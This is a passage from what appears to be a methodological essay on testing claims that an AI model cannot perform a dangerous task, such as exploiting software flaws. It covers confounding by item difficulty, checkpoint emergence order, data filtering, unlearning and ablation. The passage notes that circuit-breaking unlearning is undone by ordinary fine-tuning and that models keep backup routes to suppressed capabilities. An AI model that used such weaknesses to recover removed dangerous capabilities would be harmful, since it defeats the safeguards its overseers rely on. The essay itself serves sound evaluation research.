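Even if passing a component has no effect on passing its composite, the two results will be positively correlated across pairs whenever hard components tend to come with hard composites. Suppose that each program has one component item and one composite item, and that neither result affects the other. Half the programs are short and clear, and the model has an 80 per cent chance of passing each item. The other half are long and obscure, and its chance is 20 per cent for each. Over all pairs, the model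 passes 68 per cent of the composites whose component it passed and 32 per cent of those whose component it failed, a correlation of 0.36. Among the clear programs alone, it passes 80 per cent of the composites whether or not it passed the component, and among the obscure ones it passes 20 per cent.

The obvious remedy is to compare pairs of equal difficulty, and other models' results can help to estimate that difficulty. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often 12 models and model settings succeeded under different conditions. On their capability test, the other models' average predicted how a given model's success varied by subject, with a correlation of 0.83. Only about 4 per cent of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. These figures are for whole subjects, and individual items are probably less predictable.

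Accounting for item difficulty can shrink a correlation or even change its sign. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examines whether different models agree more than chance would predict, partly using the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Two models may agree because both pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones. When Jo and colleagues gave each item its own difficulty, the remaining correlations between models became much smaller, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. These correlations are between models rather than between items within one model, but difficulty can inflate both kinds.

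They also show that such an adjustment can overcorrect. When they fitted the same statistical model to OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed almost uncorrelated, because the fit treated questions that they all failed as hard. The resemblance appeared only with data from other developers' models. Matching paired items on difficulty carries a similar risk. If exploiting a program is hard for most models *because* its flaw is hard to find, then comparing only composites of equal difficulty removes some of the dependence that the evaluator is looking for. It would be safer to match pairs on something that does not involve the component, such as how hard the exploit is for someone who already knows the flaw.

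Some features of an item make one step easier and another harder. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) covers models that process sound, including on a composite task that uses background sound as a cue. When speech is louder relative to the background, it is easier to transcribe, but the cue is harder to hear. As the speech became clearer, two models, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, made fewer transcription errors on the component task and more on the composite. An evaluator who compared only recording conditions would see a negative relation between transcription performance on the two tasks, although transcription is part of the composite.

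Chance variation between attempts can also obscure a real dependence. Suppose that a model finds the flaw in a certain program on half of its attempts, exploits every flaw it finds and never exploits one it hasn't found. The component item (finding the flaw) and the composite item (exploiting it) are run separately, so their results are independent. In half of the cases where the model passes the composite, it will have failed the component, even though it can't exploit the flaw without finding it. Running each item many times and comparing the pass rates avoids this problem. If the step is equally hard in both items, a model that needs it can't pass the composite more often than the component. If a model exploited a program on 60 per cent of attempts but found the flaw alone on only 10 per cent, that would be evidence that it can exploit the program another way, or that the wording of the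 component item makes the step harder.

### Groups of items inside one model

Items also come from different subjects, languages and sources, so an evaluator can commit the ecological fallacy within one model too, by drawing conclusions about individual items from the averages of these groups.

For example, in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) tested whether a language model predicts a sentence better if the sentence appeared more often in its training data. Nik Khah took 747 sentences from six well-known novels and counted the exact copies of each in the published training data of two model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia. Nik Khah then measured each sentence's loss in one model from each family (a lower loss means a better prediction) and compared the difference between the two losses with the difference between the logarithms of the two counts. Comparing the same sentence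 in both models removes much of the effect of some sentences being easier to predict than others.

For the pair of models with about 7 billion parameters, the correlation across the six books was −0.94, so the family trained on relatively more copies of a book also predicted it relatively better. Within the books, the correlation was −0.084, which accounts for less than one per cent of the variance. For the pair with about 13 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.49 across books and −0.065 within them. On a subset of 585 sentences, the correlation across books for the smaller pair was −0.89.

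Six books are too few to settle what caused the correlation across them. Nik Khah suspects that the two model families predict different authors' prose well, for reasons unrelated to the number of copies. Memorisation usually increases with model size, whereas this correlation was weaker in the larger pair of models, though that difference is very uncertain. Whatever the cause, the correlation of −0.94 across books does not show how weak the relation is across individual sentences. Within single models, Nik Khah found that more copies went with slightly *higher* loss in the OLMo-2 models when the books were pooled, and with slightly lower loss within books in the two that could be checked. None of those correlations was statistically significant.

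Pooling can also hide a relation. Lu and colleagues measured how much a model's internal representations of two concepts overlap, hypothesizing that more overlap makes the concepts harder to combine. They compared this overlap with accuracy on 20 topics in each of ten languages. Across all topic-language pairs, the correlation was only weakly negative, partly because some languages are harder for the model overall. Within single languages, rank correlations on held-out facts ranged from −0.68 for Ukrainian to 0.11 for Vietnamese, and five of the ten were significantly negative.

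Across all the two-hop questions, more overlap went with more correct answers (a correlation of 0.178). Within groups of similar questions, more overlap went with fewer correct answers. When Lu and colleagues subtracted each group's average from the representations, the overall correlation became −0.210. They describe this reversal as an effect of Simpson's paradox.

Neither study relates success on a component to success on a composite, so neither measures the dependence required to support an inability claim. But the same thing could easily happen with paired items. A model may do well at both finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, and badly at both in operating systems, merely because it has seen more web code. An evaluator should therefore also compare pairs from the same kind of program, and be suspicious of a relation that appears only across different kinds.

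### Bounds when only totals are available

Developers often publish only the pass rates on component items and on the matching composite items. These two rates still bound the number of composites the model can have passed while failing the matching component. Let p be the component pass rate, q the composite pass rate, and x the share of all pairs in which the model failed the component but passed the composite.

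- x can't be larger than q, because these pairs are all composite successes.
- x can't be larger than 1 − p, because they are all component failures.
- x can't be smaller than q − p, because at most a share p of pairs can be passes on both items, and any further composite successes must come without the component.

Dividing x by q gives the share of composite successes where the model failed the component. This share lies between max(0, q − p)/q and min(q, 1 − p)/q. Dividing x by 1 − p instead gives the pass rate on composites whose component the model failed (the bottom row of the first table).

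| Component rate | Composite rate | Share of composite successes without the component | Pass rate on composites whose component the model failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 40% to 100% | 29% to 71% |
| 90% | 80% | 0% to 12.5% | 0% to 100% |
| 58.8% | 30.8% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 75% |

If a model passes 30 per cent of component items and 50 per cent of composite items, at least two fifths of its composite successes come without a pass on the matching component. The totals alone therefore show that the model does not always need to pass the component item first. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports two models that consistently did better on composed items than on the same items taken apart. One would have to account for guessing and for differences in how the two kinds of question are asked before concluding that these models don't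 need the parts.

When a model passes 90 per cent of component items and 80 per cent of composite items, at most one composite success in eight (12.5 per cent) can have come without the component. This limit is low because the model failed only 10 components in 100, so it is not strong support for dependence. The model may have passed all 10 of the matching composites, in which case failing the component did not lower its success rate on them.

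The last row uses figures from *CDR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for cleaning and refining data. Averaged across models and four domains, the success rate was 58.8 per cent on single operations and 30.8 per cent on the corresponding composed tasks. If these were one model's results on matched pairs, the composite successes could all have been in pairs where the model passed the component, or all in pairs where it failed the component. Evaluators will often face totals like these, since composites are usually harder than components, and they can then infer almost nothing from the totals about whether success on the composite depends on success on the component.

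### Multiplying stage scores

Without joint results, some researchers assume that success on one test is independent of success on another. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that work with "skills", which are written instructions for a type of task. It tests whether an agent picks the skill with the fewest privileges that is enough for a request, and whether it then stays within that skill when choosing software tools. The two stages used separate sets of requests, and the second gave the agent the correct skill. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the right skill for 54.8 per cent of requests and exactly the right tools for 26.1 per cent. To estimate how often it would get both right, *FORTIS* multiplies the two scores, which gives 14.3 per cent. This was the highest estimate among the ten models, and the lowest was 6.4 per cent.

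The paper calls the product an optimistic upper bound because it ignores errors that carry over from a wrong choice of skill, and says that it assumes independence. Without that assumption, the product isn't an upper bound. If the same requests had gone through both stages, with scores of 54.8 and 26.1 per cent, the combined success rate could have been anywhere from 0 to 26.1 per cent.

Because requests differ in difficulty, a model quite likely gets both stages right more often than the product of its two scores implies. Opus 4.7 chose a skill with too many privileges, or none, for 3.3 per cent of clearly worded requests, but for 77.3 per cent of those whose wording suggested a wider scope than necessary. Tool selection was also much better on straightforward requests. Suppose that half of all requests are clear, with success rates of 90 per cent at the first stage and 50 per cent at the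 second, and the rest are ambiguous, with rates of 20 and 2 per cent. The overall scores are then 55 and 26 per cent, close to those of Opus 4.7, and their product is about 14 per cent. But if the stages are independent within each type of request, the agent gets both right for 45 per cent of clear requests and 0.4 per cent of ambiguous ones, or nearly 23 per cent overall. An evaluator who multiplied the overall scores to estimate a model's chance of completing an attack would therefore make the model look safer than it is.

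*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives two conditions under which multiplying the success rates of individual steps predicts success on the composite in a single attempt. Each step must have the same chance of success inside the composite as it has alone, and successes on the steps must be independent within an attempt. With repeated attempts, the product can be too high even when both conditions hold. Suppose a model solves each of two steps half the time and gets two attempts. Its chance of solving a given step at least once is 75 per cent, so the product for both steps is 56.25 per cent. But to pass the composite, it has to solve both steps in the same attempt, and its chance of doing that at least once in two attempts is 43.75 per cent.

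### Publishing results for each item

None of these bounds and assumptions would be necessary if developers published the paired results. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for benchmark data to include each item's content, the test conditions, and each model's responses and their scores. They compare the usual practice to reporting a single exam average while withholding the evidence about how the questions worked. Their main concern is whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. For example, average scores may rise because models have improved, because test questions were in the training data or because items have become too easy, and the average doesn't show which. They have started a public repository, OpenEval, to collect such data.

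Results for single items would also help with questions of dependence, but only if composite items are paired with items that test their components. A repository of ordinary benchmarks may contain thousands of both kinds but no matching pairs, or no record of which items match, so evaluators would have to write items as pairs.

Developers have good reasons not to publish the items in a test of dangerous capabilities, since the items may be hazardous and may end up in the next model's training data. But developers could publish the results without the items. Even four numbers for each model (how many pairs had both items passed, only the component, only the composite, and neither) would replace the bounds with exact rates. Results for each pair, with the kind of program involved and an estimate of each item's difficulty, would also let outsiders check for confounding.

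### Models that fail every component item

Paired items are least useful for a model that lacks the component. If it fails every component item, the top row of the table is empty, leaving no composite pass rate to compare with the bottom row's. The correlation is also undefined, because its formula divides by the standard deviation of the component scores, which is zero. This is a floor effect, in which scores at or near zero leave little or no variation to correlate with other scores. If a model passes every component item, as Qwen3-1.7B did with 20 correct answers on each hop, there are no component failures for comparison.

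*Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robots, has a floor of this kind. Its "Mind" tasks test reasoning, its "Act" tasks test physical action, and its "Mind2Act" tasks combine the two. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52.7 per cent of Mind episodes and 39.0 per cent of Act episodes. But on four of the combined workflows, no system finished the task or averaged more than 1.2 points out of 100. Most systems failed at the first physical step, before they had to combine reasoning and action, so their failures can't show whether combining the two was the problem.

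An inability claim is often about a model that scores at the floor on tests of C, because the claim's second premise is that the model lacks C. The stronger the evidence for this premise, the less the model's own results can show about whether T needs C. The remaining evidence is one-sided. If the model genuinely solves even one composite item, it does not need C for that item. If it fails them all, it may need C, it may lack some other step, or the composites may be too hard for it in general. A few dozen failures also do not establish that its pass rate is zero. A model that would pass one composite in 20 has about an 8 per cent chance of failing 50 in a row.

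When a model fails nearly every item, an evaluator can try easier ones, so that the model passes some components and fails others. This would show whether the model depends on the step in simple programs, but it might work differently on the harder programs that the dangerous task involves. The evaluator can also compare checkpoints from before and after the model acquired the component, or supply the missing step.

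## The order in which one model acquires capabilities during training

A model that fails every component item at one checkpoint may pass many of them at a later one. Comparing the two checkpoints avoids the floor effect, and the model's size and architecture can't explain the difference because they don't change. General ability can explain it, however, because although it is constant across the items at one checkpoint, training raises it along with nearly everything else.

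If a model can exploit practice programs at a checkpoint where it can't yet find their flaws, it didn't need to learn to find flaws before it could exploit those programs. If it starts exploiting programs only after it has learned to find flaws, exploiting may depend on finding flaws, or it may be harder to learn.

### The Implicit Curriculum study

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for an order in which open language models acquire skills. Their "Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis" is that models acquire skills in a stable order during pretraining (the long first phase of training, on large amounts of text), and that composite skills emerge no earlier than their components.

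The study uses 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, putting a verb into its -ing form, translating a word and naming a country's capital. It also uses 38 composite tasks, which chain simple operations together. One asks for the -ing form in capitals, so that "run" becomes "RUNNING". Another asks for the English translation of a Spanish word, spelled backwards, so that "hola" becomes "olleh". An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected answer exactly.

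The models have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The text lists nine, but the main results table adds a tenth, Pythia-2.8B. The headline figure covers 45 pairs of models, which requires all ten (nine make only 36 pairs), but the average is nearly the same without Pythia-2.8B. For each model, Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints from at most the first trillion tokens of training. They describe the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, although 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart.

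A task's emergence time, t(task), is the first checkpoint at which the model's accuracy exceeds a threshold, which is 80 per cent in the main results. The hypothesis predicts that

t(C) ≤ t(T) for every component C of a composite T

Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by emergence time in each model. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came early in all models. Changing letter case came next, then word forms, then translation, and finally a long tail of harder and composite tasks.

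This agreement depends on using a fixed threshold. The average correlation was 0.86 with a threshold of 50 per cent, and 0.79 when a model had to stay above 80 per cent for three checkpoints in a row. But Liu and colleagues also tried relative thresholds, where a task emerges once the model reaches a set fraction of its own best score on that task. The average fell to 0.53 with a fraction of one half and 0.50 with four fifths. For one pair of models, Pythia-1.4B and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the correlation was below 0.1 with either fraction.

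Liu and colleagues suspect that weak models distort the relative measure. A model whose best score is 10 per cent reaches half of it at 5 per cent, when it can hardly do the task. That is plausible, but a fixed threshold may inflate the agreement between models' rankings. Liu and colleagues put all the tasks that a model never masters in one group at the end of its ranking. If two models fail the same hard tasks, their rankings therefore agree on those tasks, although there is no evidence of when either model would learn them.

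Even a perfectly stable order would not show that later skills depend on earlier ones. Liu and colleagues discuss an older hypothesis, by Michaud and others, that a model learns discrete skills in the order that best reduces its prediction error. Under this hypothesis, the skills follow an order even though they are independent of one another.

Models may also learn in similar stages for reasons that have little to do with prerequisites. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In every model, the probabilities assigned to words first came to resemble the words' overall frequencies, then their frequencies after the preceding word, then after the preceding two words, and so on. If most language models learn in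 much the same stages, two unrelated skills could emerge in the same order across many models.

### Composites that emerged before their components

Liu and colleagues report that 54 of 76 composites (71 per cent) emerged no earlier than their components. In 19 cases, which they call weak inversions, the composite emerged before one of its two components, and in three, which they call strong inversions, it emerged before both. They don't explain how 38 composite tasks give 76 cases, since counting every composite in all nine models would give 342.

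Some of the 54 cases were almost certain to be in order. A composite counts as in order if it emerges at the same checkpoint as its components or never emerges at all. Twelve of the 38 composites end with spelling a word backwards, and the models usually scored zero on such tasks throughout training. If these tasks make up the same share of the 76 cases, they account for 24 of the 54. Only 30 of the other 52 cases, or 58 per cent, would then be in order.

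A genuine inversion is strong evidence against a prerequisite, as with the model that can exploit programs before it can find their flaws. But an inversion between two emergence times may be much weaker evidence. If the threshold for emergence is 80 per cent and a model scores 81 per cent on the composite and 79 on the component, only the composite has emerged, even though the model is about equally good at both.

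The component test may also be harder than the step inside the composite. All three strong inversions involve the first-letter task. Liu and colleagues' example of this task asks for the first letter of "the cat went up the tree", while the composites ask for the first letter of a single word. A model might answer correctly for a single word but fail on the phrase.

Memorised answers may also cause inversions. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained models from scratch on artificial facts and found that the models memorised answers to multi-step questions before they began to generalise. A model may therefore succeed on a composite early from memory, and may still need the component for composites it has never seen. Evaluators can check this with new composite items.

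Liu and colleagues emphasise that their dependencies describe how they designed the tasks, not how a model does them. One composite task gives the model "HELLO" and asks for the French translation in lower case. They designed it as two steps, translating the word and then converting it to lower case. But the model could write "bonjour" directly, as it would in any French sentence. If this composite emerged before the lower-case task, the inversion would only show that the model doesn't follow the designers' steps.

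A model's accuracy on the simple tasks also only partly predicts its accuracy on the composites. Liu and colleagues predicted each composite's accuracy curve over training from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations in the model. When they used only simple tasks and no other composites, the prediction error increased in every model, by 13.5 percentage points on average. The predicted curves usually still had about the right shape, but their level was less accurate. An evaluator who sees a model acquire the components of a dangerous task therefore can't assume that it will soon be able to do the whole task.

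### One correlation over checkpoints and another over models

Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, calculated correlations within and across models from the same set of checkpoints. They wanted to know whether cheap multiple-choice tests could replace slow tests in which the model writes out its answer. They tested eight open models at five to nine checkpoints each and calculated three figures for each pair of tests:

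- the correlation over the checkpoints of one model, averaged over the models;
- the correlation over all checkpoints of all models pooled together;
- the rank correlation over models, after averaging each model's scores over its checkpoints.

| Written test | Multiple-choice test | Within models | Pooled | Across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 0.79 | 0.09 | −0.30 |
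| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | MMLU (academic knowledge) | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | GSM8K with a choice of final numbers | 0.48 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

SQuAD and BoolQ both test reading comprehension, and the two scores tend to rise together as a model trains. But the models that do better on one don't do better on the other, so the scores are almost unrelated when the checkpoints are pooled. By contrast, the models rank in the same order on both versions of the mathematics test, but the two scores are only loosely related during training.

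The figures across models are very uncertain. Their p-values fit a ranking of five models, not eight, and a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.30 would occur by chance 62 per cent of the time. The contrast between 0.79 and 0.09 doesn't depend on that ranking. It shows that following one model and pooling many can give an evaluator opposite impressions of the same two tests. But 0.79 is not good evidence of dependence either, because both scores rise during training.

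### Scores that rise together

Almost any two scores that improve during training will correlate over checkpoints. Suppose that two unrelated scores each rise steadily from 10 to 80 per cent over 20 checkpoints, and that each also fluctuates at random with a standard deviation of 5 points. Their correlation will be about 0.95. Written as equations, the scores at checkpoint k are

x_k = a + bk + e_k and y_k = c + dk + u_k

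where b and d are the steady gains per checkpoint, and e and u are the unrelated fluctuations. The change in x from one checkpoint to the next is b + (e_{k+1} − e_k). The steady gain is now a constant, which can't correlate with anything, so the expected correlation between the changes in x and the changes in y is zero.

Real scores seldom rise so steadily, so the result depends on the interval between the checkpoints compared. Between neighbouring checkpoints, measurement noise can hide a real relation between the changes in two scores. Over longer intervals, the changes in two unrelated scores can correlate because learning gradually speeds up or slows down for both.

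Detrending is an alternative to taking differences. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) fits a line over time to each of two series, subtracts it, and correlates what remains, then repeats this with curved trends. It calculates the correlations separately for each run and counts runs, not checkpoints, as independent observations. This is sensible because neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all of their training, so saving twice as many would not double the evidence.

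The way developers choose benchmarks can strengthen the shared trend. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish tests, treats a task as reliable if its scores have an average rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the training step. This criterion is useful for finding tests that measure progress, but any two tests that meet it already share an upward trend during training.

A model usually acquires a skill only once, so a single run provides little evidence after the trend is removed. Several training runs would help if C emerged early in some and late in others, because researchers could then check whether T's timing shifts with C's. Changing only the random seed may not produce enough variation. Michaelov and colleagues trained models of three architectures with six seeds each, and after the first 80 steps the models' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more, even between architectures.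 Researchers would probably have to change the training data to shift C's timing by a useful amount.

### Easier tests come first

Composite items are generally harder than their components, so one would expect most composites to cross a fixed threshold later even if learning the components did not help the model learn the composites.

It would be useful to compare the composite with simple tasks that it does not contain. If the capitalised -ing form depends on the -ing form, it should emerge later. But if it also emerges after most other simple tasks of similar difficulty, such as forming a plural, its place in the order is little evidence of dependence. Liu and colleagues do not report this comparison, so one can't tell how many of the 54 cases in order reflect dependence and how many reflect difficulty.

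The choice of threshold can reverse the order in which capabilities emerge. Suppose accuracy on C rises quickly to 75 per cent and stays there for a long time, while accuracy on T starts rising later but climbs steadily to 90. C emerges first if the threshold is 50 per cent, but T emerges first if it is 80. An evaluator should therefore look at the whole curves, or at least report the order for several thresholds.

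### What happens between checkpoints

If a model acquires C and T between the same two checkpoints, the data show a tie. When checkpoints are 20 or 50 billion tokens apart, the model could have had T for some time before it acquired C. Saving checkpoints more often would help, but scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports two runs in which pass counts on a 19-item test varied between nearby checkpoints, from as low as 14 to at least 18. On a test of that size, a change from 14 to 16 is enough to cross a threshold of 80 per cent.

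Fluctuations tend to make emergence times too early, because a single lucky result can cross the threshold. A model with a true accuracy of 70 per cent has an 11 per cent chance of exceeding 80 per cent on a test of 20 items. Over five checkpoints with independent errors, its chance of doing so at least once is 43 per cent. Liu and colleagues' stricter rule, which requires accuracy to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints, makes such premature emergence times much less likely. However, they do not report how this rule changes their count of inversions.

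Elicitation matters here too, because early checkpoints are often poor at following instructions. In *No Second Run* (2026), a model's average score fell slightly over one stretch of training, from 61.41 to 60.76, but rose slightly over the same stretch, from 66.22 to 66.83, when the researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint a little before testing it. If the test of C requires an unusual answer format and the test of T does not, the model may seem to acquire C late when it has only learned the format late. The apparent inversion is then not evidence of when the model learned the skill itself.

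### Learning a skill and keeping it

The order in which a model acquires capabilities bears mainly on prerequisites for learning, and even there an earlier skill may help without being necessary. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a method in which a small model learns from successive checkpoints of a larger one instead of only from the finished model. They attribute part of the speed-up to the simpler intermediate lessons that these checkpoints provide. That doesn't rule out the possibility that the small model could learn the same things more slowly without those lessons.

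Checkpoints can also provide evidence about whether performing T requires C, if a model loses C during training and can still do T. Scores do sometimes fall. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) followed several small models trained on visual puzzles. Their accuracy on ARC-AGI, a separate set of puzzles, often peaked before their accuracy on new puzzles of the kinds they had trained on. The ARC-AGI accuracy then declined and at most partly recovered. An emergence time records only the first success, so evaluators who have the checkpoints should also test later ones for C to detect such losses.

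### From small open models to a frontier model

Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters, because their developers publish intermediate checkpoints and the developers of frontier models seldom do. Hangya and colleagues left out safety-related tests because they considered their models too small for such tests. Liu and colleagues used tasks simple enough for models of about a billion parameters to learn eventually. These studies also cover only pretraining, but a frontier model may acquire much of its skill at long tasks, such as breaking into a network, in later training.

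Frontier developers could repeat these studies on their own checkpoints and publish the order in which capabilities appeared without publishing the models. That would be worthwhile, but it would not provide all the evidence an inability claim needs. If the model about to be released has never had C, testing its checkpoints may show that it can do T anyway, which would refute the claim, but can't show that the model would gain T after acquiring C. For that evidence, the developer has to either use other models and argue that this one would learn in the same way, or give this model C and test it again.

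## Removing or supplying a suspected prerequisite in one model

If a developer changes whether a model has capability C and leaves everything else alone, any change in its performance on task T must come from C. Comparisons across models, items or checkpoints can't establish that C is responsible, because something else may vary along with it, such as general ability, the difficulty of the programs or the amount of training. For example, removing a model's ability to find flaws doesn't change the programs, so if the model then stops exploiting them, their difficulty isn't the reason.

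Researchers usually express the result as a difference:

effect of C on T = pass rate on T with C − pass rate on T without C

The success rates before and after removal should be measured on the same items, with equal effort to elicit the capability. A prerequisite claim requires the rate after removal to be zero, so a large drop isn't enough. Suppose removing the ability to find flaws lowers a model's success at exploiting programs from 60 to 20 per cent. That ability clearly matters, but either the model has another way to exploit some programs or the removal was incomplete.

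### Removing knowledge from the training data

One way to keep a model from learning something is to leave the relevant text out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text and filtered the data for the others using key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. The filter removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

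O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent of these questions right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

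The filtered models did well, however, when the information was in the prompt, as did the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by giving the models abstracts of biology papers along with 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written from them. Having these facts in memory is therefore a prerequisite for answering only when the model can't look them up. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the result doesn't show that a model could carry out a long task from a library of papers.

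A more serious limitation is that C and T are nearly the same here, since the test asked for the facts that the filter removed. Finding out whether a separate task, such as planning an experiment, needs those facts would require testing both kinds of model on that task. These models were probably too weak for that, because O'Brien and colleagues trained them only to the point of answering half of the standard WMDP-Bio questions correctly.

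Filtering also produces a second model instead of altering a finished one, so an evaluator studying an existing model has to remove the knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning.

### Incomplete removal

Unlearning often suppresses knowledge without deleting it. O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. On the original tests, this worked about as well as filtering, but fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it. Those articles could hardly have taught the model the missing facts, so it must still have had them. The same fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, which also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the kind of biology text the filter had removed.

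The models with circuit breaking also did badly when the abstract was in the prompt. If an evaluator uses circuit breaking to test whether a task needs stored knowledge, a failure might only show that the model can no longer use the knowledge, even when given it.

Researchers often test whether a model has lost knowledge by measuring how quickly it relearns it. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model that had undergone an unlearning method called RMU needed at most 50 steps of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model at predicting text on the removed topic, while a strictly filtered model needed 350.

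But a model can also learn quickly because it knows related things. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data excluded the programming language Rust. Only 17.6 per cent of its attempts at Rust compiled (could be translated into a form a computer can run), compared with 44.7 per cent for a model trained on unfiltered data. When the researchers put Rust back into the training data, the filtered model closed half the gap in predicting terms in Rust documents after 9.4 million tokens. The unfiltered model had needed 450 million tokens from the start of its training to reach the same accuracy. The filtered model presumably learned faster because it already knew about programming, not because it already knew Rust. Fast relearning is therefore weak evidence that a capability was latent, unless researchers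 also measure how fast an otherwise similar model that never had the capability learns it.

A model may also stop showing a capability long before it loses it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network that learned an artificial grammar and was then fine-tuned on text that used only half of the grammar's rules. It soon stopped producing the deleted rules. But when the researchers gave it the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, it usually continued with a second half that fitted. This required it to work out which symbol the first half stood for, an ability that deteriorated only much later. If a model can still do T after such a removal, the reason may be that it still has part of C.

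### Damage to other capabilities

The opposite error occurs when the intervention removes too much. Filters usually select text by topic, and texts on one topic teach many things. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) calls filtering a blunt instrument because its classifier picks out words related to the subject of a dangerous capability, not words that directly improve the capability. If a filter for virology also removed much of the text about designing experiments, a model might then fail to plan even an experiment that required no virology.

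Ordinary benchmarks may miss such damage. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) generates harmless questions to find ones that the unlearned model can no longer answer, both close to the deleted topic and further away. It discards any question that the deleted text itself would answer, since unlearning is meant to make the model fail those. An evaluator could add a control by removing a similar amount of text on an unrelated subject. If T declines just as much in the control, its decline after the removal of C is weak evidence that T depends on C.

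### Back-up routes

Researchers can also ablate a component of a trained network, meaning they switch it off while the network runs. Because they don't retrain the network, it can't learn a new way to do the task, but it may already have a second way.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers switched off one layer of a language model recalling facts, other parts of the network compensated for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect in many later layers of several models, although the repair was partial and noisy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a well-studied task in which a model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. When researchers switched off the components that normally supply the name, a back-up component took over, and the components that normally suppress the right name had less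 effect.

These studies concern small parts of a network, and a capability such as finding flaws is probably spread over many of them. But the same can happen with whole capabilities. In the earlier example, a model might normally find flaws by reading the code (F) but also be able to find them by feeding the program random inputs (R).

| | F present | F removed |
|---|---|---|
| R present | Succeeds, using F | Succeeds, using R |
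| R removed | Succeeds, using F | Fails |

The original model uses F but doesn't need it. Once F is removed, the model needs R, which it didn't need before. An evaluator who removed F and then studied the altered model might therefore wrongly list R as a prerequisite of the original. Showing that the original model finds flaws by reading code also wouldn't show that removing this ability makes the model safe.

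Developers often fine-tune a model after unlearning to repair general damage, and the model may learn the second route to T during this fine-tuning. Its success at T then doesn't show that the original model had that route. However, if outsiders can fine-tune the original model, they may be able to teach it the same route, and the inability claim has to account for this.

### Supplying the missing result

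If the model under evaluation has never had C, the evaluator can't remove it, but can do the step that requires C and test whether the model can do the rest. For example, the evaluator can tell the model where the flaw is and ask for the exploit. This also avoids the floor effect, because a model that fails every component item can still succeed at some composites with help. The benchmark *Classroom Final Exam* used this design when it gave models the earlier steps of a problem.

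When an evaluator suspects that a model lacks several prerequisites, they can supply them separately and together. *LUMINA* (2026) does this for AI agents on multi-step tasks. It can give the agent the plan, give it the current state of its environment, or shorten its prompt by deleting the earlier steps. Deleting those steps makes sense only if the agent also gets the state, which it could not reconstruct without them. That leaves three settings (no help with the state, the state with the full prompt, and the state with a shortened prompt), each with or without the plan, for six in all. If the plan alone and the state alone make no difference but the two together do, the agent lacked both.

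A hint also changes the prompt, so a good experiment has to rule out that any extra text would have helped. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) does this for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. At 300 positions taken from games, the researchers compared four conditions:

- no extra information;
- a description of the position in which they had replaced the facts with random legal values;
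- other text of the same length;
- the relevant facts about the position, as worked out by Claude Opus 5.

The random values test whether the format of the hint changes what the agent does, and the text of equal length tests whether the agent merely reacts to a longer prompt. In a separate experiment with eight whole games per level, the agent also received facts taken directly from the game. This helps separate mistakes in Opus 5's descriptions from an agent's failure to use correct descriptions.

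A hint can easily contain more than the missing step. Someone who explains why a line of code is unsafe has also explained part of how to exploit it. Evaluators can check for this by giving hints in stages, first the file, then the function, then the line, and finally the explanation. If the model succeeds only with the explanation, the result doesn't show that locating the flaw was all it lacked. If a long task requires finding flaws repeatedly, a single hint at the start would underestimate how much the ability to find them would help the model.

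If the model succeeds only with the hint, the missing step is probably what stops it on these items. But this supports an inability claim only for settings where no person or tool provides that step.

### Fine-tuning and latent capabilities

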